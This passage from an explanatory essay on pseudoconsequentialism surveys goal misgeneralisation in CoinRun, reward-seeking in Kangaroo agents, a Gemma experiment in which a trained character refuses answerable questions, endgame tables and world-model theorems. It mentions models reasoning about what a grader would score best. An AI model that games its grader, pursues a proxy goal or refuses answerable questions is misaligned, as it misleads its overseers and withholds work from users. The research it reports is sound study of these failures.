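About 130 people also took part, each playing one of 15 games. They practised for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original game for 15 minutes and an altered version for another 15. Their average scores rose clearly in 13 of the 15 games, while most of the agents' scores fell sharply. However, the people could keep learning while playing the altered version, whereas the agents' policies were frozen. A person who lost a few points to the idle opponent could start watching the ball more closely. The comparison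 therefore doesn't separate the difference between people and networks from the effect of learning during the altered game. A fairer comparison would let the agents learn for 15 minutes too, or count only people's first few attempts.

Kangaroo shows why a low score can be misleading. The player is a mother kangaroo who must climb to her captured joey while monkeys attack her. When Blüml and colleagues removed the monkeys and the coconuts they throw, PPO's score fell from 13,525 to 0. But Delfosse and colleagues explain that punching monkeys earns more points than rescuing the joey, so agents tend to stay near the bottom and punch. Without monkeys, punching earns nothing, so the condition that the act must still lead to the effect is no longer met.

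The Kangaroo agents had learned to do what earned points, but points were a poor measure of what the game's designers intended. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for getting closer to the joey, and their readable agents then completed the level. In Pong, the agents learned to depend on the wrong thing even though the points measured exactly what the designers wanted.

### CoinRun

A policy in a changed environment may lose its skill, or it may keep the skill and steer toward a different outcome. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) call the second failure goal misgeneralisation, and their experiments in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* were the first to demonstrate it deliberately. They argue that it could be more dangerous than a loss of skill, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can cause much worse results than an incompetent one.

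The best-known experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for collecting the coin. During training the coin was always at the far right. The researchers then put it in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, usually without collecting the coin. Running right no longer reliably led to the coin, but the agent was as good at it as before.

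They found similar behaviour in other games:

- In a maze where the cheese had always been in the upper right corner, the agent went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.
- An agent that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials.
- In a game that rewarded only the opening of chests, each chest used up one key. Keys were scarce in training and plentiful in the test. The agent went out of its way to collect keys it didn't need, and sometimes spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of its own keys in the corner of the screen.

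Langosco and colleagues count a network as having a goal if an agent heading for some goal would be more likely to produce the observed path than a device, meaning a policy that isn't optimising anything. The network doesn't have to represent the goal. They tried the definition on paths they had generated in a small grid. A path to the goal's former location had a 99.99% probability of coming from an agent. The probability was about 7% for a policy that had memorised one route and moved at random when it started somewhere else. Since the test uses only behaviour, a pseudoconsequentialist can pass it.

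Another experiment suggests that the CoinRun agent was not choosing moves for their expected value. Its training method, PPO, trains an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses these estimates to judge whether a move turned out better than expected. In 950 images from the game, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no significant difference. The researchers then let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, so an agent that acted on them would have stopped there. The agent instead ran through the wall all 114 times it got there.

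Pong is harder to classify. Delfosse and colleagues treat it as a case of the wrong goal, as if the agents were trying to keep level with the opponent's paddle. But an agent that was trying to hit the ball, and used the opponent's paddle to locate it, would make the same moves, and its failure would be a loss of skill instead. We can't tell from the scores which description is right, and if the policy makes no forecasts, it isn't clear what other evidence would settle it.

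### Policies that earn the same reward

Running right and going to the coin required the same movements in every CoinRun training level, so they earned the same reward. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy according to its actions and the rewards that follow, so no amount of training on those levels could have favoured one over the other. The outcome depended on which was easier for the network to learn. Langosco and colleagues suggest that a network is likely to learn a substitute for the intended goal if the substitute involves simpler features or gives more frequent feedback.

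A few levels that separate the two may not be enough. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove this for training that maximises average reward. Let α be the share of training levels in which the two goals call for different behaviour, and let the return in each level lie between 0 and 1. A policy that always pursues the wrong goal loses nothing in the other levels and at most 1 in these, so

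average loss ≤ α × 1 + (1 − α) × 0 = α.

If the cheese is in the corner in 99% of training mazes, an agent that always goes to the corner averages within 0.01 of the best possible result. This agent is good enough to end training if the threshold for stopping is within 0.02 of the best. It will fail in almost every maze if the cheese is usually somewhere else after training.

The proof shows only that training can end with such a policy. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level, and the agent learned to find coins anywhere. Variety helped much less in the maze. When Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner, the agent kept using the location as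 a guide until the region was quite large. So there is no general rule for how much variety is enough.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training the agent to minimise its worst regret in any level instead. A policy's regret in a level is the best possible return there minus the return the policy gets. During training, an adversary keeps choosing the levels where the agent's regret is highest. The agent that always goes to the corner has an average regret of at most 0.01 in the original mix, but its regret may be close to 1 in a maze with the cheese elsewhere, so the adversary will choose such mazes until the agent learns to find the cheese. They prove that a policy whose worst regret is within a small amount ε of the minimum loses no more than ε on average after any change in the mix of levels.

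This guarantee assumes that the adversary can find the revealing levels and that the reward is correct in them. It does not cover kinds of situation that the designers could not create. In experiments with small grid worlds, existing methods of this type were more robust than training on randomly chosen levels, but they sometimes failed too.

It may also be possible to correct a policy without new rewards. The paper *CoinRun* (2023), named after the game, reports that an agent learned to go for the coin when it continued training on levels where the coin had been moved, although it received no information about reward there. Simply repeating what earned reward could not achieve this, so the result depends on what the learning method adds.

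### Two policies in one language model

More training can also make a model worse at something it could already do. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built an example with Gemma 3 1B, a small language model from Google. They put the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front of easy multiple-choice science questions and wrote answers for two imaginary characters. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, and Bob does the opposite. Each answer begins with the character's name.

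After fine-tuning on equal numbers of both characters' answers, the model answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob otherwise. The researchers then trained it with reinforcement learning on 480 questions with label A, rewarding only correct answers. It then answered as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 under label A and fell from 0.40 to 0 on the same questions under label B. Training on label B instead had the opposite effect.

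The training probably taught the model little about science, since the original Gemma model scored 0.651 before any fine-tuning or reinforcement. Reinforcement mostly restored an ability that the fine-tuning had hidden half the time, and it did so by selecting a character who refuses to use that ability under label B. The feedback continued, but none of it depended on what the model did under that label.

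Barzdukas and colleagues stress that their construction is artificial. They put the refusals into the model themselves, so the experiment shows that training can produce this failure, but not that it does so in ordinary models. They also measured accuracy at temperature zero, where a language model always outputs the most likely next word. This seems to have exaggerated small differences between the characters' shares. At temperature one, where the model picks words at random according to their probabilities, accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.60 in preliminary runs, the doubling expected when Alice's share goes from half to nearly all.

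In three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, training on either set of questions also reduced performance on the other. The same happened when two different sets of exam questions replaced the artificial labels, and when the characters were distinguished by whether they reasoned in English or Chinese instead of by their names. But the researchers had difficulty making several of these changes at once.

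#### Why the common policy wins

Barzdukas and colleagues also analyse a simplified mixture in which training changes only the shares of the policies and not the policies themselves. Let w_i be the share of policy i, r_i its average reward in training, and v the average reward of the whole mixture. If a softmax turns preferences y_i into shares, the policy gradient gives

dy_i/dt = w_i × (r_i − v).

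This is the earlier equation with whole policies in place of single actions. Any policy that earns less than the maximum provably shrinks to nothing over time. If two policies both earn the maximum, the more common one keeps increasing relative to the other, because the factor w_i makes its preference grow faster. Under the replicator equation, which lacks this factor, the ratio between them would stay the same.

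This mattered in another of their experiments, where they labelled questions with years and built a model from three policies. One policy answered questions up to 2024, one up to 2025 and one up to 2026, and each refused later questions. They made up 80%, 15% and 5% of the fine-tuning transcripts, respectively. Reinforcement on questions from 2025 raised the 2025 policy's share to 81%. The 2026 policy would have received the same reward on those questions and would also have prepared the model for questions from 2026, but it started out a third as common as the 2025 policy. Solving the equation with the proportions in the transcripts gives the 2026 policy a share of about 7% when the 2025 policy reaches 81%.

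Further training on questions from 2026 raised the 2026 policy's share to 96%, but accuracy on questions from 2027 stayed at zero. The model remained a year behind, much as a population trails a moving optimum. Selection also had no better variant to favour for 2027, because none of the three policies answered those questions. The result is a reason for caution about "online training", the proposal to keep an AI system reliable by regularly retraining it on recent tasks. Retraining corrects behaviour on the tasks it includes, but later tasks may still bring out behaviour that it never tested.

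### Whether reward becomes the goal

In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued on the forum LessWrong that reinforcement learning does not necessarily produce systems that seek reward. In his view, reward changes a network by strengthening whatever computations led to the rewarded action, and these need not include any representation of reward. So an agent that has never interfered with its own reward signal has never been reinforced for doing so.

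The CoinRun agent fits this view well. Only coins gave it reward, yet it ran past them. Langosco and colleagues conclude that training a model to maximise a reward does not guarantee that it will pursue that reward. However, this is weak evidence about more capable systems, because a network that sees only the screen of a simple video game has little opportunity to learn that a reward signal exists.

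The main reply is that training selects policies by the reward they earn. A system that understands how its trainers score it, and acts to get a high score, will earn at least as much reward as one that pursues a substitute goal, and more whenever the trainers make mistakes. Training should therefore favour such a policy if it appears. Ajeya Cotra made a similar argument in the same year. Barzdukas and colleagues cite recent reports that language models reason about what a likely grading system would score best, which suggests that such a policy is no longer hypothetical.

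The reply depends on training that includes cases where seeking reward gets more reward than pursuing the substitutes. When CoinRun levels had the coin in a random place instead of always at the end, the agent learned to go for the coin. But reaching the coin always gave the reward, so an agent that wanted reward itself had no advantage. Graders of real tasks make mistakes, so training on those tasks may well include cases where such an agent does have an advantage.

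Turner's claim also fits model-based learners less well than some other designs, because they are built to maximise predicted reward. But their predictions can misgeneralise just as a policy can. A planner that used the CoinRun critic to evaluate its forecasts would have gone to the wall at the end of the level and stayed there, wherever the coin was.

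## Hard cases for the definition

By Arbital's definition, a pseudoconsequentialist has no explicit model and makes no explicit forecasts. The definition is easy enough to apply to a spider, but harder when people or other programs made the forecasts beforehand and built the results into the system.

### Forecasts made in advance

The air conditioner is the simplest case because its engineers did all the forecasting before it was built. It runs its compressor whenever the room is warmer than the setting, even if someone has left the windows open.

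A thermostat would need very little to become a consequentialist. Suppose it also records that the air conditioner cools the room by 3 °C an hour. If the room is at 28 °C and should be at 22 °C by six o'clock, the thermostat can calculate that starting at four will be early enough and starting at five will not. It now has a model consisting of a single number, and it uses that model to compare the results of different actions. So a system can choose by forecast without being at all intelligent.

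A chess endgame table is a harder case. It lists every position with only a few pieces left and gives the result of perfect play from each. The largest complete tables cover hundreds of trillions of positions, with up to seven pieces including the kings. A program builds the table backwards. It starts with the positions that are already checkmate, then marks the positions from which a player can give checkmate in one move. Next it marks the positions in which every move by the opponent leads to one of these. It repeats these two steps until it can mark no more positions.

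During a game, another program works out the position after each legal move, looks up each position in the table and chooses the move that leads to the quickest win. An entry such as "White mates in 23" is an explicit and correct forecast, but the program that built the table made it long before the game. The playing program looks only one move ahead and takes the rest from the table.

Suppose someone makes a second table from the first, listing only the best move for each position. A program that uses the second table plays exactly the same moves without any forecast. By Arbital's definition, only the first program is a consequentialist, although no one could distinguish the two by their moves.

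Neither program can revise the stored part. Some older tables ignored the fifty-move rule, which allows a player to claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. A program that relied on such a table could head for a checkmate so far off that its opponent could claim a draw first. Programmers could add the rule to a program that searches, but to include it in the tables they had to compute them again.

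In a 1981 paper, *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up its replies. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation of a certain length. When someone types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. Block concluded that such a machine might pass for a person but would have no intelligence except that of its programmers. The programmers considered how each reply would fit the conversation, but the running machine only matches text.

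Nobody could build this machine. If a person could choose among 1,000 sensible messages at each turn, the number of possible sequences would exceed the number of atoms in the observable universe (roughly 10^80) by the 27th message.

A Q-learning program may also store its values in a table, but those values come from past rewards. The entries in the other tables come from somebody's forecasts, which is why an endgame table gives the right move even in positions that have never occurred in any game. Arbital's definition puts a table of best moves in the same class as the spider's instinct, and that class seems too broad for this purpose.

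### A network that copies a search engine

Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, searches through possible moves and replies. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used it to evaluate 15.3 billion moves from ten million online games, or about 24 years of computing time at 50 milliseconds per move. They then trained neural networks to predict the evaluations.

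The study's largest chess network does no explicit search when it plays. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. It can't have memorised most of the answers, because only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in the training data.

Stockfish made the forecasts before the network's training began. How much forecasting remains when a network plays depends partly on what it learned to predict. Ruoss and colleagues compared three designs:

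- A move-rating network receives a position and a possible move, and predicts the chance of winning that Stockfish would give. The player chooses the move with the highest prediction.
- A position-rating network receives only a position. A program applies the rules of chess to find the position after each legal move, and chooses the one that the network rates worst for the opponent.
- A move-copying network directly predicts which move Stockfish would choose.

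The position-rating player is a consequentialist that looks one move ahead, using the rules of chess as its model. The move-rating network outputs an explicit forecast of the result but has no separate model of how the board changes. The move-copying network appears to have neither a forecast nor a model. In smaller versions, the move-rating design solved 83.3% of puzzles, the position-rating design 77.5% and the move-copying design 65.7%. Much of the difference came from the amount of training data, so these scores are not evidence that an explicit model helps.

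A stored judgement can also leave out something a plan needs. The training data gave every forced checkmate a 100% chance of winning, whether it took three moves or thirty. In an overwhelming position, the move-rating network may therefore keep switching between winning lines and never finish the game. Ruoss and colleagues dealt with this by using Stockfish when the top five moves all appeared to be winning. An endgame table that recorded only wins, draws and losses would have the same defect, and recording the distance to checkmate removes it.

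None of this settles whether a network has learned to look ahead internally. Arbital claims that an AI that imitates a human consequentialist "must be representing consequentialism inside itself somewhere". Block's table is a counterexample in principle, since it would imitate people without representing consequentialism at all. But a network with 270 million parameters cannot store an answer for every chess position, so it has to compute its answers somehow.

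Some direct evidence comes from Leela Chess Zero, a chess program whose policy network learns to predict how often the program's own search will visit each move. Jenner and colleagues studied puzzles that this network solves without any search (*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, 2024). *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes their main experiment. Jenner and colleagues ran the network on a slightly altered position and copied its internal activity for one square into a run on the original position. This had an unusually large effect on the network's choice when the square was where the player's following move would land. They could also work out that later move from the network's internal activity.

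The network therefore seems to compute part of what will happen and use it to choose a move, though nobody programmed it to. It is unclear whether such a forecast is "explicit", since finding it took special methods. The experiments also followed only one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several lines. They were done on Leela, so the copies of Stockfish may work differently.

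### History as a model

Some people would call this behaviour consequentialist. The essay *Where do you get your capabilities from?* defines consequentialism broadly, as considering the consequences of different options and searching for one that works. It counts both reinforcement learning and evolution as consequentialists, though it calls evolution "a very inefficient one" that uses its own history as a model of the future.

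This view has some merit, because a planner's model usually comes from the past too. The driver in the earlier example expects to find chocolate at the supermarket because the supermarket has had it before. If the supermarket has stopped selling chocolate and the driver hasn't heard, the trip will fail for much the same reason that a web fails in a valley without flies.

But selection does not use its history the way a planner uses a model. In the earlier example of two variants that swapped fitnesses, a planner that only assumed each generation would be like the last would have switched variants one generation after the swap. The population took 13 generations just to lose its majority of the worse variant. The number of surviving copies explains this delay, and no forecast we might attribute to evolution does.

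A commenter on the essay objected that if an agent changes its policy when it feels pain and keeps it when it feels pleasure, it would count as a consequentialist "even if the policy is pure reflex". The broad definition does seem to have this result, though whether that is a fault depends on what the word "consequentialist" is meant to be used for.

The essay is about where abilities come from, and the broad sense is useful for this question because it separates systems that became capable through a search over consequences from those that copied a capable system. The essay predicts that imitation alone will not make a system much more capable than the one it imitates. The chess networks fit this prediction so far. Against other programs, the best of them was rated about 400 points below the version of Stockfish it learned from.

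The narrow sense is better for predicting what happens when circumstances change. Gwern contrasts fast methods that may be mistaken with slow selection on real outcomes. A market has both, since managers make plans and bankruptcy removes firms whose plans turn out badly. If a government announces a tax for next year, managers can prepare for it now, but bankruptcy can't remove a firm for failing to prepare until the failure has cost it money. Someone who called both managers and bankruptcy consequentialist might expect them to respond in the same way.

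Both views describe natural selection in the same way, as a mindless process that depends on what actually happened. The choice between them still matters because people draw conclusions from the word, for example that evolution should have responded to contraceptives as soon as they appeared.

### Whether the policy would adapt

A test that doesn't require looking inside a system would be convenient. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) count a system as an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that blocks a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

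Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The chances of getting it are

right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

left: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30,

so the mouse should go right. If the cheese is on the right with probability only 0.1, the two results change places and the mouse should go left. It should also go left if the cheese stays where it was but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse slides the wrong way three times in four. A mouse that changes its policy in these cases, once it has had a chance to find out, counts as an agent.

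Suppose a Q-learning program takes the mouse's place, with cached values of 0.70 for right and 0.30 for left. Someone then moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left. If the program keeps learning at a rate of 0.1 and tries both directions equally often, its values will average about 0.49 for right and 0.51 for left after seven tries of each. The learning system is an agent by this definition because it will come to prefer left.

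If the programmers freeze the policy just before the cheese moves, the values stay at 0.70 and 0.30. The program goes right every time and gets the cheese on 30% of its attempts. The frozen policy is therefore not an agent, although when it was frozen it had the same numbers as the policy still in training and differed only in that its numbers could no longer change.

Kenton and colleagues accept this result. In their terms, only a change made before a system settles on its policy can affect the policy. They treat a thermostat similarly. If a heater began to cool the room, an existing thermostat would not adapt, but designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat. So they count the thermostat as an agent only when it is taken together with the process that created it.

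The test picks out systems that can still change, whether or not they forecast. The Q-learning program passes because it adapts, even though it has no model of the squares. Natural selection should also pass, given enough generations, because spiders in the valley without flies would evolve to build lower webs.

A system that does forecast can also fail to adapt. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) describes a move-copying network that was trained on ordinary chess and tested on Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king. Black wins by capturing everything White has. Ordinary Stockfish can't play Horde because it searches for checkmate, so the network played against a special version.

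The network had not been trained on Horde, yet 96% of its moves were legal. Playing Black, it won 76 of 250 games against deliberately weakened opponents, though it finished last of the six players in the tournament. It had not adapted to the new goal, but its old policy partly suited the game because capturing pieces is usually a good idea in ordinary chess too.

Telling a planner from a system that merely learns requires checking whether it adapts before it has tried the changed action, as in the revaluation tests on rats. Behavioural tests can in principle reveal more, since *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) gives an algorithm that recovers facts about an environment from a policy's choices.

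The test also depends on how the experimenter describes the situation. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that whether their method classifies something as a decision may depend on which variables the description includes. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the method finds an agent in one description but not in another, though the two are essentially the same causal model.

### Judging by behaviour

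The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a more permissive approach, the intentional stance, in which an observer predicts a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. In Dennett's view, if such predictions are reliable enough, there is no further question of whether the system *really* has beliefs and desires.

The stance works very well on an endgame table. Some wins in these tables take more than 500 moves, many of which even grandmasters can't explain. But an observer who assumes that the program wants to win will predict the result correctly.

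One objection to the stance is that it treats a table of best moves like a player who thinks ahead. Block's table raises the same problem for conversation, but a defender of the stance can reply that this table is impossible to build, so anything that really talks like a person must work in some other way. That reply doesn't work for endgame tables, because they exist. The stance can establish that a system behaves *as if* it chose actions for their effects, but Arbital's definition also depends on how the system produces the behaviour.

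Whether behaviour involves a forecast could matter in law, where some acts are illegal only if someone intends a particular result, such as driving a competitor out of business. Ashton and Franklin (2025) argue in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* that a model-free policy can have intent even though it only looks up its actions, because people's habits can be intentional without deliberation. But one legal definition they use requires the actor to believe that the act might bring about the result, and to act because of that belief. A cached value fits this definition poorly because it contains no record of the result. Human habits also differ from such a policy in that people can usually say what their habits are for.

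Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the intentional stance into a calculation. They describe a device by its response to each input, and an agent by the goal it pursues. If the two kinds of system are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

One test case is a triangle that moves around a grid containing four coloured balloons. The triangle is either an agent, which has one of the balloons as its goal, or a device, which reacts only to its last move and whatever is in the square ahead. Either may make mistakes at an unknown rate.

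Suppose the triangle takes ten steps to the right across empty squares, and each step is the single best move towards the red balloon but a wrong move towards the other three. The formulas give this path a probability of about 1/44 for an agent and 1/286 for a device, so the probability that the triangle is an agent is 87%. If the same ten steps had led away from every balloon, that probability would be less than 0.1%.

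Langosco and colleagues used this approach in their grid experiments. Its verdicts are nearly the opposite of those Kenton and colleagues reach. Orseau and colleagues note that the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is a strong candidate for the intentional stance even though it only reacts to positions, because "it wants to win" is a much shorter description than a list of its weights. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is too cold" is about as short as "keep the room near the chosen temperature".

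Kenton and colleagues object that this method considers only what a system actually does, so it may count the rock in the pipe as an agent because the rock happens to be the ideal size. The objection is stronger for pseudoconsequentialism, because a frozen policy and a planner may behave identically as long as the environment stays the same, and the method must then give them the same probability of being agents.

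### A matter of degree

In some cases it is clear whether a system makes a forecast. A game-playing program that reads its moves from a table does not, and one that searches ten moves ahead does. Systems between these two differ in how far ahead they forecast and how much the forecasts affect what they do.

The position-rating player calculates one move ahead and relies on its network for the rest. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that Leela's network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and about more than one line of play. How much it does so depends strongly on the position, so the same network may look ahead in one position and rely on simpler patterns in another.

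A forecast may also exist without deciding the action. Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 puzzles in which the middle layers of Leela's network favoured the right move but the final output was a different move. The look-ahead seemed to work normally in these positions, but most of the solutions required a sacrifice, and the last layers tended to favour safer moves. When the researchers altered the network's internal activity to weaken this tendency, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

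The network also has a separate output that estimates the chance of winning from a position. In 97% of these puzzles, this estimate was higher after the right move than after the move the network chose. Consequentialist cognition requires choosing an action *because* of a forecast, and in these puzzles the network apparently had the forecast but did not act on it.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* also favours a continuous measure over a yes-or-no verdict, but it measures how well a goal predicts behaviour. A table of perfect chess moves would presumably score very high on this measure while forecasting nothing. A pseudoconsequentialist is a system that strongly appears to pursue a goal but does little or no forecasting. Apparent goal pursuit and forecasting can both vary from one task to another, so the term describes a system's behaviour on a particular task better than it describes the system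 as a whole.

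## Whether broad competence requires a world model

A chess program that reads its moves from an endgame table can play perfectly without forecasting anything, but its table serves only one goal. If its owner wanted it to lose as quickly as possible, it would need a different table, whereas a program that searches ahead would need only a new way to score positions. This suggests that a system without forecasts will struggle as its goals and circumstances multiply. Several theorems are meant to make this idea exact. They state that any system that succeeds across enough goals or environments must contain a world model. If they are right, a pseudoconsequentialist can succeed only across a limited range of goals and environments.

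In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that a machine could behave intelligently by continually sensing and reacting to its surroundings, without explicitly representing them.

### The good regulator theorem

The oldest of these results comes from a 1970 paper by the control theorists Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. A regulator is anything that acts to keep an outcome steady, as a thermostat does with temperature. Conant and Ashby measured steadiness by entropy, which is zero if the outcome is always the same and rises as the outcome becomes less predictable.

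Suppose a room is cold on half of all mornings and comfortably warm on the rest. Heating makes a cold room comfortable and a warm room stuffy, and an unheated room stays as it was. A regulator that heats the room only on cold mornings makes it comfortable every day, so the entropy of the room's final state is zero. If the regulator instead tossed a coin on cold mornings to decide whether to heat, the room would stay cold on a quarter of all mornings, and the entropy would be 0.81 bits.

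The proof extends this to any system. If a regulator sometimes responds to the same state with different actions, and these lead to different outcomes, it could lower the entropy by always choosing one of those actions. If they lead to the same outcome, varying the actions has no benefit. So the simplest of the best regulators always responds to a given state with the same action.

Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model because each state of the system corresponds to one action, and their theorem establishes no more than that correspondence. In this sense, the rule "heat when cold, otherwise do nothing" is a model of the room, although a thermostat that follows it cannot predict how long the room will take to warm up. A table that lists the best move for each chess position would also count as a model.

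The correspondence can even be empty, because the regulator may take the same action in every state, as Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models*. Low entropy is also a strange standard of success, because a heater that keeps a room at 45 °C every day meets it perfectly. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, add that the theorem relies on premises that are very unlikely to hold in practice.

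In 2021 John Wentworth, a researcher who writes on LessWrong, proposed a repair. In his version, the regulator observes the system and stores something in memory before it learns which of many goals it has to serve. If the goals are varied enough, the memory must keep everything the observation revealed about the system's state, because the regulator can't tell which part it will need. Later theorems also rely on variety, either in the agent's circumstances or in its goals.

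### Adapting to announced changes

*Robust agents learn causal world models*, a 2024 paper by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind, considers an agent that has to make a decision in an environment that somebody has changed. The agent knows what the change was but has had no practice since. The paper's example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. The doctor can't experiment on patients at random, so to decide well from the first day, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

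The paper proves that, for almost all decision problems of a certain kind, the agent's best choices under a large set of such changes determine a complete causal model of whatever affects its success. The model includes which variables influence which others, and with what probabilities.

A simple example shows how an observer could recover this from choices alone. Suppose that an agent bets on whether a road is wet and wins if it is right. The observer wants to know how likely rain is to leave the road wet, but can see only the bets. The observer makes it rain and tells the agent that a machine will then dry the road with probability d. If rain alone leaves the road wet with probability 0.8, the chance that it is wet at the end is

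0.8 × (1 − d),

which falls below a half when d passes 0.375. The agent therefore stops betting on "wet" at that point, and the observer can calculate that the original probability was 0.5 / (1 − 0.375) = 0.8.

The observer can do the same in dry weather with a machine that wets the road. If the agent switches to "wet" when the machine's probability of wetting the road passes 0.375, the chance of a wet road with neither rain nor the machine must be (0.5 − 0.375) / (1 − 0.375) = 0.2. The observer has learned, without seeing the road, that rain raises the chance of a wet road from 0.2 to 0.8. This is a causal effect and not only a correlation, because the observer controlled the weather.

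The result still holds approximately if the agent does slightly worse than the best possible. The errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to the shortfall, and the model may miss weak causal links.

The theorem amounts to a very general revaluation test. A rat passes one test of this kind if it stops pressing a lever before it has earned any of the spoiled food, but the agent in the theorem has to pass them all, including those that change things it cannot observe. Enough of the agent's answers determine the probabilities of everything that affects the outcome. This is surprising because each answer can be as simple as yes or no, although a critic might say that requiring the agent to pass every test nearly assumes the conclusion.

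A more serious limitation is that the proof covers only decisions that do not affect the environment, such as a bet on whether a road is wet. The theorem doesn't apply to a rat's turns or a Pong player's moves, because these change what happens next, although according to the paper it could probably be extended.

### Pursuing many goals

The 2025 theorem does cover actions with effects. Richens and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the goals. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in and can get from any state to any other. The chance that an action leads from one state to another never changes.

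A goal consists of steps such as "eventually reach the kitchen" or "be in the hall at the next moment". A goal can combine steps in a sequence or as alternatives. Its depth, n, is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent must achieve every goal of depth n or less with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability, so δ is 0 for a perfect agent and 1 for one that may always fail.

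Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one particular state to another. The theorem states that an observer can calculate an estimate of P from the agent's choices, with

error ≤ √[2 × P × (1 − P) / ((n − 1) × (1 − δ))].

If P is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.22 for goals of depth 11, 0.07 for depth 101 and 0.02 for depth 1,001. The estimate becomes more accurate as the agent masters longer goals.

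#### How the choices reveal the model

Suppose a robot on an icy floor tries to step right from a certain square, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.7. An observer who doesn't know this number gives the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. It can press a red button and then succeed at most k times in ten attempts, or press a blue button and then succeed more than k times. The robot must choose a button before the first attempt.

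The chance of at most six successes in ten is 35%, so for k = 6 a perfect agent presses blue. The chance of at most seven is 62%, so for k = 7 it presses red. The observer sees the robot switch at seven and estimates the probability as 7/10. The robot does not have to take a step for this, because its choice of button already reveals its prediction.

The observer's estimate is less precise when the agent is less reliable. If δ is 0.5, the agent may choose the worse button whenever that button has at least half the better one's chance of success. It could then press either button for k = 6 or k = 7, and the observer would estimate a probability somewhere between 0.6 and 0.8.

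Richens and colleagues tried a version of this method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents had learned from records of random movement. At every depth, they failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about the agents. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

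#### Short-sighted and narrow agents

The theorem does not apply to agents that care only about the next moment. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of a perfect agent of this kind cannot be used to infer any limits on the transition probabilities. Such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to produce the state it wants. It makes the same choice whether the two available actions work 90% and 60% of the time or 20% and 10%.

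The theorem also does not apply to an agent with a single goal, however distant. The Pong player only has to win at Pong, so nobody can offer it different alternatives and watch where its preference changes. A fixed rule could be perfect for that one goal. The theorem therefore sets no limit on how well a pseudoconsequentialist can do one thing.

Both theorems also assume that the agent has to succeed without practice. Natural selection has achieved very broad competence without a model, producing organisms that thrive in deserts, hot springs and the deep sea, but it had many generations to adapt them to each place. The limit on pseudoconsequentialism therefore applies to finished policies and to learners that have too little time to learn.

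An agent that meets the theorem's conditions need not know about very rare transitions. It also may not know which of two things that change together causes the other, because the transition probabilities are usually compatible with either answer. The 2024 theorem does require this causal knowledge, so an agent must know more to adapt to new environments than to pursue new goals in a familiar one.

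### Whether the agent uses the model

The theorems show that an observer can work out from a system's choices what its actions are likely to lead to, but not that the system itself works this out. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they have proved only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it.

In principle, a table could list the robot's correct button for every goal. The table would encode the probability 0.7, since an observer could recover it from the entries, but a robot that used the table would calculate nothing. As with the endgame table, the forecasting would have happened earlier and elsewhere.

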